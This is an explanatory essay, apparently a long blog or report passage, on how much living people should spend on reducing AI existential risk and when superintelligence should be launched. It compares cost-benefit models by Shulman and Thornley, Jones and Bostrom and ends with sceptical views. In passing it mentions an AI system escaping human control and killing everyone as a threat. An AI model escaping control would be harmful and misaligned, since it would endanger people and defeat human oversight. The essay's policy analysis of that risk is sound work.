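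Alexander also doubted that counting future generations would often change what anyone does, and he had to contrive an example in which it would. In it, a donor can either lift a billion people out of poverty for certain or buy a 1% chance of preventing a nuclear war that would kill all 10 billion people on Earth. If poverty is a tenth as bad as death, both options are worth 100 million lives to someone who counts only the living. Someone who also counts future generations would much prefer the chance of preventing the war. But no donor can lift a billion people out of poverty for certain, and Alexander admitted that he included that option to make the two values equal.

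In a comment on the essay, the philosopher William MacAskill, a leading advocate of longtermism, agreed that a sane world would do far more about global catastrophes even if everyone cared only about the next 20 years. But he worried that people who join the cause for selfish reasons might lose interest if AI progress slowed down, or try to speed it up if they decided that AI would probably make their own lives wonderful.

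Alexander gave people a motive to pay for prevention, but he did not work out how much they should pay.

### A $400 billion package

Shulman and Thornley start from Toby Ord's estimates that the next hundred years carry a 10% risk of existential catastrophe from AI, a 3% risk from engineered pandemics, and a 5% risk of full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of avoiding all of them is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%. The risk of at least one is therefore about 17% for the century, or 1.85% per decade if every decade is equally dangerous.

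A global catastrophe would kill at least 5 billion of the world's almost 9 billion people, so if the chance of one this decade is 1.85%, each person's chance of dying in it is at least five-ninths of that, or about 1.03%. After allowing for people who will die of something else first, Shulman and Thornley put the average American's risk at about 1%, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

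They then add up the cost of a package of measures that the United States could fund for ten years.

| Measure | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Pandemic defences from the Biden administration's 2023 budget request, extended to ten years | $176.4 billion |
| A network that monitors wastewater and waterways for new pathogens | $122.4 billion |
| A larger budget for the Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion |
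| Measures against nuclear war | up to $10 billion |
| AI safety research and governance | up to $10 billion |
| Total | $319.6 billion |

To be cautious, they round the total up to $400 billion. They assume that the whole package would lower the risk of a global catastrophe this decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. From this, they calculate that each American's risk of death would fall by 0.055 percentage points, which across 330 million people would save 181,500 lives on average. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the Department of Transportation used for 2021, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.

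Shulman and Thornley also suppose that the government pays the whole cost now and the benefit comes only after ten years. Discounting at 7% a year reduces the benefit from $1.27 trillion to $646 billion. About 80% of that, or $517 billion, goes to Americans alive today, so the benefit to them alone exceeds the package's $400 billion cost.

The value of a life and the discount rate come from government guidance, and the population figures are uncontroversial. But the 0.1-point reduction in risk is Shulman and Thornley's judgment. They defend it by asking the reader to imagine an enormous number of worlds that fit everything we know about ours. They think the package would plausibly prevent a global catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of those worlds, and their best guess is five in a thousand. The costs of the nuclear and AI measures are also rough guesses.

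The 1.85% does not enter the calculation of benefits. It only makes a reduction of 0.1 points more plausible, because that is about a twentieth of the total risk. If the true risk were half as large and the package still removed 0.1 points, the benefit would be the same. The result therefore depends most on how much the package reduces the risk. On the cautious assumptions, the package is worthwhile for living Americans only if it lowers the risk by at least about 0.08 points. With a reduction of 0.5 points, a value of $11.8 million per life and a discount rate of 3%, the benefits to all Americans come to $8.05 trillion, more than 20 times the cost.

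The benefit exceeds the cost by much less, if at all, when we put a dollar value on years of life instead of deaths. At $100,000 for each year of healthy life, Shulman and Thornley value the 0.1-point reduction at $412 billion. If 80% of that goes to people already alive, their share is about $330 billion, which is less than the rounded cost of the package and barely more than the unrounded cost.

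### The part of the package that concerns AI

Ord estimates that AI is the largest of the three risks, but only about 3% of the money would go to AI safety. Nearly 94% would go to preventing pandemics, which can be justified with little appeal to global catastrophe. Shulman and Thornley cite an estimate that Covid-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, and they note that pandemics this bad happen about once a century. Lowering the annual risk of another from 1% to 0.8% would therefore be worth up to $32 billion a year, and the package's pandemic measures cost about $30 billion a year.

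Nobody can defend the AI measures in this way, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes, so they have to justify their own $10 billion cost. On the same cautious assumptions, they are worth it to living Americans if they lower the risk of a global catastrophe by about 0.002 percentage points, or one chance in 50,000. Ord's estimate of 10% per century is about 1% per decade, so AI safety work would have to remove roughly a five-hundredth of the risk. It is fairly plausible that $10 billion would achieve this, although the effect has not been measured.

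Ord himself has criticised the calculation. He argues that a government should judge each part of a package separately, because if the whole package only just passes, some parts probably fail. The calculation also gives a much worse result outside the United States. Britain has about a fifth as many people and, by Ord's estimate, values each statistical life about a fifth as highly, so the same spending would bring Britons about 1/25 of the benefit. Thornley replied that the original assumptions were deliberately conservative and that smaller countries could share the cost.

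Ord's point about Britain also applies to AI. If Britain alone paid for a $10 billion programme, the programme would have to lower the risk by about 0.05 points to be worth it to living Britons. It is much harder to be confident of a reduction that large than of one of 0.002 points.

Shulman and Thornley prefer an argument from living people's interests partly because they think the longtermist argument justifies too much sacrifice. If losing all future generations would be an overwhelming moral loss, then even tiny reductions in risk are worth huge sacrifices. A government that accepted this might cut Social Security and medical care to pay scientists large salaries to stop working on risky technologies, or to build sealed colonies whose residents train to restart civilisation. It would then lose the next election. Voters would probably accept spending roughly what their own safety is worth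 to them, and Shulman and Thornley think this would reduce existential risk by almost as much as the longtermist policy.

Ord doesn't think longtermists have to go that far. They can accept limits on what a government may demand of living people. In *The Precipice*, he proposed aiming to eventually spend perhaps 1% of world output.

### What a selfish person would pay

The economist Charles Jones asks how much of their income a purely selfish person should give up to reduce AI risk. He considers only AI, so his answer doesn't depend on the value of pandemic defences.

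Jones begins with Covid-19, which killed roughly 0.3% of Americans. The United States lost nearly 4% of its GDP as people cut back on economic activity to avoid infection. Many experts think AI is at least as dangerous over the next decade, so he suggests a similar sacrifice could be worthwhile.

He rightly puts little weight on the comparison. The pandemic was short, and there is little reason to think that 4% was the ideal amount. The 0.3% is also the death rate after people had changed their behaviour, so we can't infer from it how many deaths the lost output prevented. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, adds that people who stayed at home mainly reduced their own risk, whereas a country that pays for AI safety reduces everyone's.

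Jones's main argument uses the value of a statistical life. If that value is $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000, which is more than a year's GDP per person ($85,000). Spread over 20 years, that is between 5% and 6% of income a year. A person would pay this much to remove the risk completely, but how much they should pay to reduce it depends on how well the spending works.

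In the model, she can spend part of her income on mitigation, which leaves her less to consume now but gives her a better chance of living out the rest of her life. She should keep spending until one more dollar of safety is worth no more to her than one more dollar of consumption. If *s* is the share of her income that she spends, this means that

*s* / (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

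Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones puts the risk at 1% and assumes that effectiveness is at least 0.01, so 1% more spending would reduce the risk to 0.9999% or less. The value of life is $10 million divided by average consumption of $56,000 a year, or about 180 years' consumption. Multiplying 0.01 by 1% by 180 gives 1.8% of income.

The 0.01 is the weakest of these numbers. In slides discussing the paper, Lashkari (2023), in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, puts two question marks over the step that uses it. (The slides carry a 2023 date, although the paper they discuss is from 2025.)

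Jones then builds a fuller version in which effectiveness depends on how much people are already spending. In its baseline, a 1% risk arrives in ten years, and no amount of money can remove more than half of it. Spending one year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, bringing the risk down to 0.75%. Another year's GDP would remove half of what remained of that part, and so on. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. The next table shows how this figure changes when he varies one assumption at a time.

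| Change from the baseline | Best share of GDP per year |
|---|---|
| None | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable part | 7.2% |
| The danger is five years away | 16.9% |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2% |
| One future generation counts | 29.5% |

Nobody knows the right inputs, so Jones also ran 10 million simulations, drawing each uncertain input at random from a range. The risk, for example, could be anything from 0% to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. (This is the 8% figure that Leigh's lecture mistakenly calls Jones's baseline.) In 33.1% of the runs the best level was zero, because the risk was very small or money could do little to reduce it. When Jones counted one future generation as well, the average rose to 18.4% and the share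 of runs at zero fell to 15%.

These are very large sums. For comparison, Lashkari reports that total AI investment was about 1% of US GDP and that US spending on climate change was between 0.6% and 1.2%.

### A problem with the units

The large numbers seem to come partly from a mistake about units. In slides from August 2025, Jones states that spending a year's GDP lowers the risk from 1% to 0.75% in his baseline. That costs $85,000 per person, but at $10 million per life, a reduction of a quarter of a percentage point is worth only $25,000. A selfish person would not pay for it, and a second year's GDP would reduce the risk by only half as much as the first.

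Yet in the baseline she spends 15.8% of her income for ten years, or about 1.6 years' income in total, and her risk falls by 0.33 percentage points. Even if we value the rest of her life at the full 180 years' consumption, that reduction is worth only 0.6 years' income.

Jones appears to measure income in two different units in his model. One unit is ten years' GDP when he calculates what mitigation achieves, but one year's GDP when he calculates what a life is worth. A life worth 180 years' consumption should therefore enter the model as 18 units, but it enters as 180, so the model gives survival ten times the weight it should.

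The August slides keep the same calibration and results. The abstract of the chapter Jones published later in 2025 also keeps his conclusion that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is usually justified. Neither Lashkari nor Chevalier mentions the units, although Lashkari sets the guess of 0.01 beside the baseline of 16%, apparently to question how both could be right.

Dividing the value of life by ten in the baseline has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten, because the model multiplies the two. After that change, Jones's answer for a 0.5% risk is the correct answer for a 5% risk, and his answer for 1% is correct for 10%. The last column below is calculated from his equations.

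| Risk over the decade | Best share in Jones's results | Best share with consistent units |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 8.3% | 0% |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0% |
| 1%, with one future generation | 29.5% | about 5% |
| 2% | 23.2% | 0% |
| 5% | not reported | 8.3% |
| 10% | not reported | 15.8% |

With everything else at its baseline value, spending nothing is best until the risk passes about 2.4%. By a rough calculation, the share of simulation runs in which spending nothing is best also rises, from a third to about five-sixths.

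The simple formula has the same problem, because its 1.8% is a share of one year's income, paid once. Spread over ten years, that is 0.18% a year, or about $54 billion a year for the United States.

### How much of the case survives

If the risk is high enough, people should still spend enormous amounts for purely selfish reasons. Jones cites a survey in which AI researchers' median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. Anyone who expects a risk that large within ten years should want to spend 8% to 16% of GDP a year, even with consistent units. (The researchers were not estimating the risk for the next ten years in particular, so their answers are only loosely comparable with Jones's 1%.)

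At a risk of 1%, though, the best level of spending in the corrected baseline is zero if only living people count, and about 5% of GDP if just one future generation counts too. Spending on the scale Jones has in mind, at the risk he assumes, therefore depends on counting future generations, which he set out to show was unnecessary. Leigh's case for large spending relies on Jones, so it also needs either a higher risk or more effective spending.

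The corrected result of zero rests on a very pessimistic guess about how much spending can reduce the risk, and it is quite plausible that spending would be more effective. On Jones's baseline assumptions, $400 billion would lower the AI risk by less than 0.005 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley expect the same sum to lower the combined risk by at least 0.1 percentage points, more than 20 times as much. This disagreement accounts for most of the difference between the two analyses, and neither side has data to settle it.

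The model also treats the first billion dollars as almost exactly as useful as the hundredth. If early spending in fact achieves much more than later spending, a programme costing a few billion dollars could be very good value even if spending a sixth of GDP would be very poor value.

Jones ends his slides with a smaller figure, calling it straightforward to justify spending a third of 1% of GDP, or $100 billion a year. Over ten years that costs about $3,000 per American, which is worth paying if a life is valued at $10 million and the spending lowers the risk by 0.03 percentage points. Under his baseline assumptions it would lower the risk by only 0.011 points, so even this amount is justified only if the spending is somewhat more effective than he assumes. Gilson (2026) quotes Jones as saying that he can't give the exact number.

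Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner also favour very large spending, based on a separate model. Their summary of *The Economics of p(doom)* reports that even a small probability of catastrophe justifies large investments in safety. In some of their cases, a person weighing her own interests would prefer that nobody develop transformative AI at all.

### Do people value survival this highly?

All these calculations assume that everyone dying is as bad as the sum of the individual deaths, and that people would pay to avoid it at the same rate they pay for safer cars. Chevalier compares these assumptions with what the United States spends on asteroid defence.

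By her rough estimate, the United States has spent at most $3 billion on detecting and deflecting asteroids. She guesses that this halved the risk, lowering the chance of an asteroid wiping out the American population over ten years by about 1.2 in 100,000. Across 340 million people, that is about 4,000 lives saved on average, at $0.75 million each. Americans therefore pay for protection from asteroids as though a life were worth a tenth of the $7.5 million figure in Jones's work, which allows for people being ten years older when the danger arrives.

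They don't seem to dislike asteroid defence. In a 2023 Pew survey that Chevalier cites, only 9% of American adults thought NASA should not do it. An asteroid that struck in the next ten years would mostly kill people alive now, so the absence of future generations can't be the main reason for the low spending. She considers other reasons, including free-riding between countries, the difficulty of judging tiny probabilities, and the possibility that people regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the deaths.

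If the last of these is correct, $10 million per life is far too high for this purpose. But a much lower value could still justify more spending on AI. At $0.75 million per life, a $10 billion programme is still worthwhile for Americans if it lowers the risk of extinction by about 0.004 percentage points, or one in 25,000.

People are also less selfish than the person in Jones's model. In a later extension of the model, a person divides her income between her own consumption, AI safety and aid that saves lives abroad. The extension uses the aid that countries already give to measure how much consumption they will sacrifice to save a stranger. AI safety might save about 8 billion people at once, so a country that pays for such aid should, to be consistent, also spend more on AI safety. This raises the best level of spending on AI safety from 1.8% of GDP to 4%.

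The 4% starts from Jones's 1.8%, so it inherits the problem with the units and is probably much too high. The reasoning is still useful, because foreigners who are alive today would make up most of the dead. A voter who cares about them even slightly has a much larger stake than her own safety, and she doesn't need any view about people who have yet to be born. (Aid budgets are an imperfect measure of how much she cares. Governments give a lot of aid for reasons other than saving lives, and several have cut it recently.)

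### Officials and voters

Ord also objects that, even if every number were right, cost-benefit arguments would have very little influence on voters or elected politicians. He thinks they have some influence on civil servants, who have to put fairly routine decisions through such tests. Many of the people who would gain from a cost-benefit test find the method boring, and some find it repellent. In his view, concern for future generations can move the public in a way that cost-benefit analysis can't.

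Thornley answered that he and Shulman were proposing a standard for deciding what to fund, and that campaigners could use other arguments, including longtermist ones, to get governments to meet it. Ord said that if this was the claim, his and Thornley's views were close.

That settles most of their disagreement about policy, but it leaves open how voters respond to a danger to themselves. Alexander thought that "you and everyone you know" might die was a strong pitch. MacAskill was less sure, citing message tests in which the public liked appeals to the safety of their children and grandchildren. When the same researchers asked how much the government should prepare for each of about ten risks, AI came last, although MacAskill didn't think that result meant very much.

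## The view that living people also have much to gain from AI

If superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) arrives in 2035, most of today's adults will still be alive. With timelines this short, AI could cure living people's diseases, but it could also kill them.

The researcher Matthew Barnett argues that the interests of living people favour developing AI quickly. He thinks policy should usually benefit the billions of people who are alive now or soon will be, and shouldn't give them negligible weight because of speculation about the next million years.

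Nick Bostrom gives the most detailed version of this view. In 2013 he had attributed the neglect of extinction risk to the absence of future generations. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) leaves future generations out and asks when people who already exist should want superintelligence to be launched. He compares them to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. The operation might kill the patient, but the disease will kill the patient without it. Similarly, about 170,000 people die every day that superintelligence is delayed.

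### Forty years or 1,400

Bostrom first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. He assumes that the average person would live 40 more years without it, which is roughly global life expectancy (73) minus the median age (a little over 30). If it is launched, he assumes that medicine cures ageing, so that everyone keeps the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that constant rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average.

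If the launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy as long as

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which means *x* < 97.1%.

If superintelligence added only 20 years, for a total of 60, the limit would be 33.3%. If it also made life twice as good, the two limits would rise to 98.6% and 66.7%.

The 97% figure depends on valuing a year of life in the 3300s as much as next year. With a constant yearly death rate *m* and a discount rate *r*, a person's expected years are worth 1/(*m* + *r*) years today. At a 3% discount rate, the 40 years are worth 18 and the 1,400 years are worth 33, so the limit falls from 97% to 44%. If superintelligence adds only 20 years, discounting lowers the limit from 33% to 15%.

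All four limits are above AI researchers' median estimates of existential risk, which were 5% or 10% in the survey Jones cites. So if the only options were now and never, and Bostrom is right about the medicine, a selfish person who believed those researchers should choose now.

### How long to wait

People could also wait while researchers make AI safer, and Bostrom spends most of the paper on how long they should wait.

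His basic model assumes that about 2.5% of people die of ordinary causes each year before the launch, and that safety research removes a fixed share of the remaining AI risk each year. If that share is 10% and the risk starts at 50%, the risk falls to 45% after one year and 40.5% after two. Waiting another year is worthwhile as long as the research improves people's odds of survival by more than ordinary deaths reduce them.

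The benefit of more research balances the deaths during the delay when the risk falls to about 19%. At that point, another year of research would raise the chance of a successful launch from 81% to 83%, a relative gain of about 2.3%, while roughly 2.5% of people would die before they could benefit. A risk that starts at 50% takes 9.4 years to fall that far, and one that starts at 20% takes eight months.

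In the model, long delays are best when research reduces the risk fast enough to make waiting worthwhile but too slowly to remove most of it soon. With a starting risk of 50%, it is best to launch immediately if research removes 1% of the risk each year, because waiting achieves so little. The best delay is 9.4 years if research removes 10% a year, but only 3.9 years if it removes 50% and 1.7 years if it removes 90%.

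Bostrom then adds complications one at a time. In the next table, research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, and each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

| Model | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 3% discount rate | No delay | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
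| Life is twice as good after the launch | No delay | No delay | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Extra years are worth less to people who already expect many | No delay | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting favours a longer wait because most of the benefit of a successful launch is centuries away, while a failed launch kills people soon. A better life after the launch favours a shorter wait. The last row reflects people's reluctance to risk the years they already have. Few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them immediately, although accepting and refusing have the same expected value if every year counts equally.

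Even the cautious person in the last row accepts a lot of danger. If the risk starts at 80%, she waits 12.5 years and then launches with a 21% chance that everyone dies. If research halved the risk each year, she would launch when it reached about 4%.

Giving extra weight to the interests of the worse off favors an earlier launch, though Bostrom doesn't estimate how much earlier. People who are old, sick or poor have less to lose if the launch fails, and many of them don't have time to wait. Bostrom rejects the argument that the launch should come later because the young deserve the extra weight, since a person who has had 70 years has already had a full life. He does so partly because very old people seem to disagree. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

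The timing of a pause matters too. Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after a system capable of AGI exists, because researchers can then test the system and use it to help them. In one scenario, the system is five years away and would carry a 50% risk if someone could launch it today. The best plan in his model is to pause for 1.3 years once it exists. If people could also choose when it exists, the best plan would be to build it right away and then take the same pause, a policy he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Under his assumptions about research, skipping the five years raises the risk at launch from about 20% to about 26%, but in the model the earlier launch is worth the added risk.

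He doubts that governments would carry out a pause well. They might stop civilian work but exempt the military, or drive development into countries that take less care. If chips kept improving during the pause, AI might advance dangerously fast afterward. A temporary ban might also become permanent. He is more comfortable with a leading company using up its lead to take extra precautions, since that kind of pause ends when a competitor catches up.

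### Fewer people die while waiting than the model assumes

The basic model overstates the harm of waiting. If 170,000 people die each day, about 62 million die each year, which is less than 1% of the world's population. The model puts the figure at 2.5% because it spreads deaths evenly over time, but most people alive today are fairly young and will die decades from now.

The 80-person world, with one person of each age from newborn to 79, gives a better approximation. People there also have about 40 years left on average, but only one in 80 dies in the first year. Using its death rates in Bostrom's basic model, with research removing 10% of the risk a year, changes the best delays a great deal:

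| Starting risk | Best delay with a constant death rate | Best delay with the 80-person world's death rates |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8 months | About 6 years |
| 50% | 9.4 years | About 14 years |

So a selfish population should probably wait longer than Bostrom's tables suggest. It should still launch eventually, at a risk of about 11% or 12% in these two cases, which most safety engineers would find far too high.

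### Higher incomes justify much less risk than longer lives

In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), Charles Jones models a planner deciding how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth but has a constant chance each year of killing everyone. According to Bostrom's summary, the answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, and people can tolerate far more risk if AI also lowers mortality.

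Suppose AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year and has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. People can switch it off at any time and keep the income they have reached. At the start, a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption. It makes sense to keep AI running until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because at that point the expected loss from a 1% chance of death equals the gain from 10% more consumption.

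How soon that happens depends on what people get out of becoming richer.

| Value of each further doubling of consumption | Best time to run the AI | Total rise in consumption | Chance that everyone dies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the previous doubling | 40 years | 55-fold | 33% |
| Half the previous doubling | 4.5 years | 57% | 4% |
| A quarter of the previous doubling | 2.4 years | 27% | 2% |

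In the first row, people take a one-in-three chance of extinction to become 55 times richer. In the other two rows, they stop within five years because they soon have most of what money can give them and value staying alive more than getting richer. In an earlier paper, Jones found that under many standard assumptions safety eventually takes priority over growth, and that the best growth rate sometimes falls to zero. Those assumptions include the one in the first row, where people stop only after 40 years.

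Unlike extra consumption, an extra year of life doesn't lose its value as a person gets richer. Suppose someone has all the consumption she wants, can expect to live another 40 years, and discounts the future at 1% a year. If AI halved her yearly risk of death, she could expect 80 years instead, and she should accept up to a 36% chance of immediate death to get them.

For a comfortable voter in a rich country, the case for accepting a large AI risk depends almost entirely on medical advances. A poor person has more to gain from economic growth and could reasonably accept more risk for it.

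### Age changes the bargain

The average person in these models has 40 years left to live, but individual voters may have many more or far fewer. Bostrom points out that old people may die before a delayed launch, while young people have time to wait for a safer one. The results of his formulas therefore depend on how many years a person has left. In the last two columns of the table below, superintelligence is assumed to bring 1,400 years of life, and research to remove 10% of the risk each year.

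| Years left without superintelligence | Highest acceptable risk if it adds only 20 years | Risk at which to stop waiting | Best delay if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 67% | 48% | 4 months |
| 20 | 50% | 32% | 4.3 years |
| 40 | 33% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 60 | 25% | 13% | 12.7 years |

The real differences are probably larger. Under the formulas, someone with 60 years left has a 1-in-60 chance of dying each year, but a healthy 20-year-old's chance is less than a twentieth of that. She would lose very little by waiting ten years, so she should be willing to wait longer than the table indicates.

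If the choice is between building AI now and never building it, and success would give people 1,400 years of life, age hardly affects how much risk of catastrophe is worth accepting. The maximum is 99% for someone with ten years left to live and 96% for someone with 60.

An old person who thought only of herself would therefore be a poor ally for anyone trying to slow AI down, even though she can vote and might well die in the catastrophe. But few old people think only of themselves. Bostrom gives the example of someone who would like a later launch for the sake of a beloved grandchild. He also mentions the opposite problem, which is that if the people in charge of a pause are always healthy and not very old, each new group may have its own reasons to keep postponing the launch.

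### Objections

The mathematician Olle Häggström, who names Bostrom as one of the biggest influences on his thinking about AI, was appalled by the paper. In *Full speed ahead!*, he objects that it counts only people alive today and mostly only their well-being, giving little weight to what they want for others or for the world after their deaths. He thinks that if you asked an ordinary person what chance of being killed by AI in 2030 she would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, she wouldn't answer 95%, or even 1%, but would find the question absurd.

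Häggström also objects that the paper does not mention consent. He accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he thinks developers should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's population.

Bostrom answered similar complaints in the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, saying that he doesn't regard the person-affecting view as the whole truth about ethics, but that it is useful to work out the implications of one part of a complicated view at a time. As for consent, a patient presumably makes the final decision about surgery, but someone still has to work out the risks so that the patient can decide sensibly. This is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it leaves open who should decide for everyone, since a heart patient who chooses surgery doesn't put 8 billion other people at risk.

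A related objection is that living people care about their children and about whether humanity survives. Bostrom thinks concern for family roughly cancels out, since people who would wait for their children's sake also have parents who can't wait that long. That seems plausible for living relatives. He doesn't extend this argument to concern for humanity's survival, which he leaves for a possible separate analysis.

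The selfish calculation leaves out concern for what happens after one's own death, and this makes a large difference. Suppose people had a fairly modest concern of this kind and would give up a tenth of their own life expectancy to make humanity's survival more likely. In the basic model, with a starting risk of 50% and research that removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, they could then wait nearly 20 years before launching AI instead of 9.4, and the risk at launch would fall by about two-thirds, from 19% to about 6%.

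People disagree about how many have such a concern. One commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* argued that most people care mainly about themselves, their families and their friends, and cited falling birth rates as evidence. This is weak evidence that they don't mind whether humanity survives, because people may have fewer children for many reasons. Another commenter argued that if earlier generations had followed the paper's reasoning, they would have gambled everything on very slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago.

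The 97% figure is easy to quote and misuse. Häggström worries that policymakers will take *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* literally. He expects Bostrom to distance himself from the paper's conclusions when critics attack them, by saying that they only follow from one moral view. Bostrom conceded in comments on the paper that people might well quote it loosely in support of developing AI faster. He had advised readers not to dwell on the exact numbers, and the paper states that its analysis doesn't on its own support any particular policy.

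He has also said that the figure shows when a launch would raise life expectancy, and that he never meant it as an acceptable level of risk. By the same arithmetic, killing 97 people in every 100 for certain so that the other three could live for 1,400 years would also raise life expectancy, yet almost everyone would consider it monstrous. He answers that killing people may be morally different from letting technology progress, even if the expected results are the same. If so, something besides the expected results matters, and expected years of life can't settle whether to launch either.

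Finally, the large numbers all depend on superintelligence extending everyone's life enormously. Bostrom calls the 1,400 years conservative because it leaves out stranger possibilities, such as copying a mind into a computer. He expects AI just short of superintelligence to save few lives quickly, because new treatments have to pass clinical trials and then reach billions of people. Superintelligence might design better drugs, but somebody would still have to make and pay for them. If the average person had only a one-in-ten chance of getting the treatment and otherwise lived 40 more years, her remaining life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years, and the 97% limit would fall to 77%.

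Medical research might also slow ageing without superintelligence, and people would then lose much less by waiting. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, a system capable of AGI already exists and the initial risk of catastrophe is 50%. The best pause is 1.3 years at today's death rates. It rises to 6.3 years if medicine lowers the death rate to that of a healthy 20-year-old, and to 14.9 years if people also discount the future at 1.5% instead of 3%. He gives no probability for such a medical breakthrough, although it would change his answer more than many of the factors he models in detail.

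### Delay and safety spending are different things

Nearly everything above concerns delay. Delay harms living people because some of them die before the benefits arrive, and the more they expect to gain from AI, the greater the harm. Safety research that goes on while development continues does not cause this harm, so people who want AI soon still have reason to support that research.

Large expected gains from AI make safety research more valuable. If a successful launch gives each person 1,400 years of life, lowering the risk by one percentage point adds 0.01 × 1,400 = 14 years to everyone's life expectancy. If AI doesn't extend life, the same reduction adds 0.01 × 40 = 0.4 years. Someone who believes Bostrom's figures should therefore value a given reduction in risk 35 times as highly as someone who expects AI to bring danger but no benefits.

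Discounting shrinks this difference but doesn't reverse it. At a 3% discount rate, one percentage point is worth about 0.33 years to the first person and 0.18 years to the second.

Shulman and Thornley's $10 billion AI programme would cost about $30 per American and would only just be worthwhile for living Americans if it lowered the risk by 0.002 percentage points. At a 3% discount rate and $100,000 for each year of healthy life, that reduction is worth about $36 to someone with 40 years left. If she also expects a successful AI launch to give her 1,400 years of life, the reduction is worth about $65 to her, more than twice the programme's cost per person.

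Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, finds it worrying that people who care only about their own survival should accept even higher risks than the few percent he thinks could be rational for humanity as a whole. Giving these people better safety techniques may therefore not always reduce existential risk, because they may respond by launching sooner.

The same thing happens in Bostrom's basic model. Suppose research removes 10% of the risk each year and a sudden discovery lowers the starting risk from 80% to 50%. The best delay shortens from 13.8 years to 9.4, but the launch still takes place when the risk has fallen to 19%. Living people benefit because fewer of them die while waiting, but humanity is no more likely to survive the launch.

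This happens only if whoever controls the launch is waiting for the risk to fall. If competition between companies or countries sets the date, a discovery that lowers the risk lowers it permanently. A permanent increase in the speed of research helps in both cases. If research removed 50% of the risk each year instead of 10%, people would launch at a risk of about 3% instead of 19%.

Some safety work, such as testing, takes time. Bostrom models tests that a dangerous system is more likely to fail, and finds that they can either delay the launch or bring it forward. In one scenario they delay it by a year and a half on average and lower the risk at launch from 15.1% to 11.5%. In another they bring it forward by about ten weeks and leave the risk at 9.1%, because people have a reason to stop waiting once a system keeps passing. Tests made people better off in all eight of his scenarios, even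 by a measure that counts every month of delay as a loss.

Voters who expect AI to cure their diseases have a selfish reason to oppose a moratorium, and the old and sick have the strongest reason. Their hopes can help explain why governments don't slow AI down, but not why governments spend so little on making it safer, because the people who would gain the most from a successful launch would also lose the most if it failed.

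## The view that the danger is remote or small

The town's wall costs each resident $200 and is worth $10,000 to her because the flood is certain. If the engineers gave the flood only a 1% chance, the wall would be worth $100 to her, less than it costs. A council that refused to build it would then be saving its residents money, and neither free-riding nor the absence of future generations would be needed to explain its refusal.

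Some well-informed people think AI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe for people alive today, because they expect powerful AI to arrive late, to be fairly safe, or both. A person can hold one of these beliefs without the other. They might expect AI to outperform humans by 2030 without thinking it will hurt many people, or expect it to do so in 2090 and think it will probably kill everyone.

### Reasons to expect an ordinary technology

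The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the best-known sceptical account. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which they consider both transformative and normal. They allow that AI could eventually matter as much as the industrial revolution, but deny that this will happen suddenly.

*AI as Normal Technology* bases its claim about dates on the steps between an invention and its effects. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people start using the products, and organisations slowly rearrange their work. In slides for the paper, Narayanan gives language models as an example of an invention and an AI code editor as an example of a product. He stresses that the gap between models and products is large, and that testing a model doesn't show whether a product built on it is useful. AI could therefore improve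 enormously in a year while its economic effects take decades.

Narayanan and Kapoor take accidents and misuse seriously but regard a system that escapes human control as a speculative risk. They expect companies to trust AI with important decisions only after it has done well at less important ones. They would rather strengthen society's defences, such as computer security and protection against pandemics, than try to stop the technology from spreading. Those defences cost money, so governments may still have reason to spend even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right.

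Slow adoption is a good reason to expect wages and economic growth to change slowly, but a weaker reason to expect safety, because an AI company can run its most capable system internally long before hospitals and law firms adopt anything like it. Someone who wants help designing a virus also needs only one working system. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that this person still needs a laboratory, materials and skill, and that defenders will have AI too.

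Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, puts the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI at effectively zero, according to *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), which gives the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy's estimate as 99%. LeCun has long argued that language models will not reach human-level intelligence and that researchers need a different design. He also argues that intelligence doesn't make a system want to dominate anyone, and that engineers can build in goals and limits and improve them with experience.

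LeCun's argument about when human-level AI will arrive applies to language models, not to AI in general. He is working on an alternative to them, and if he succeeds, human-level AI might come sooner than his criticism of language models suggests.

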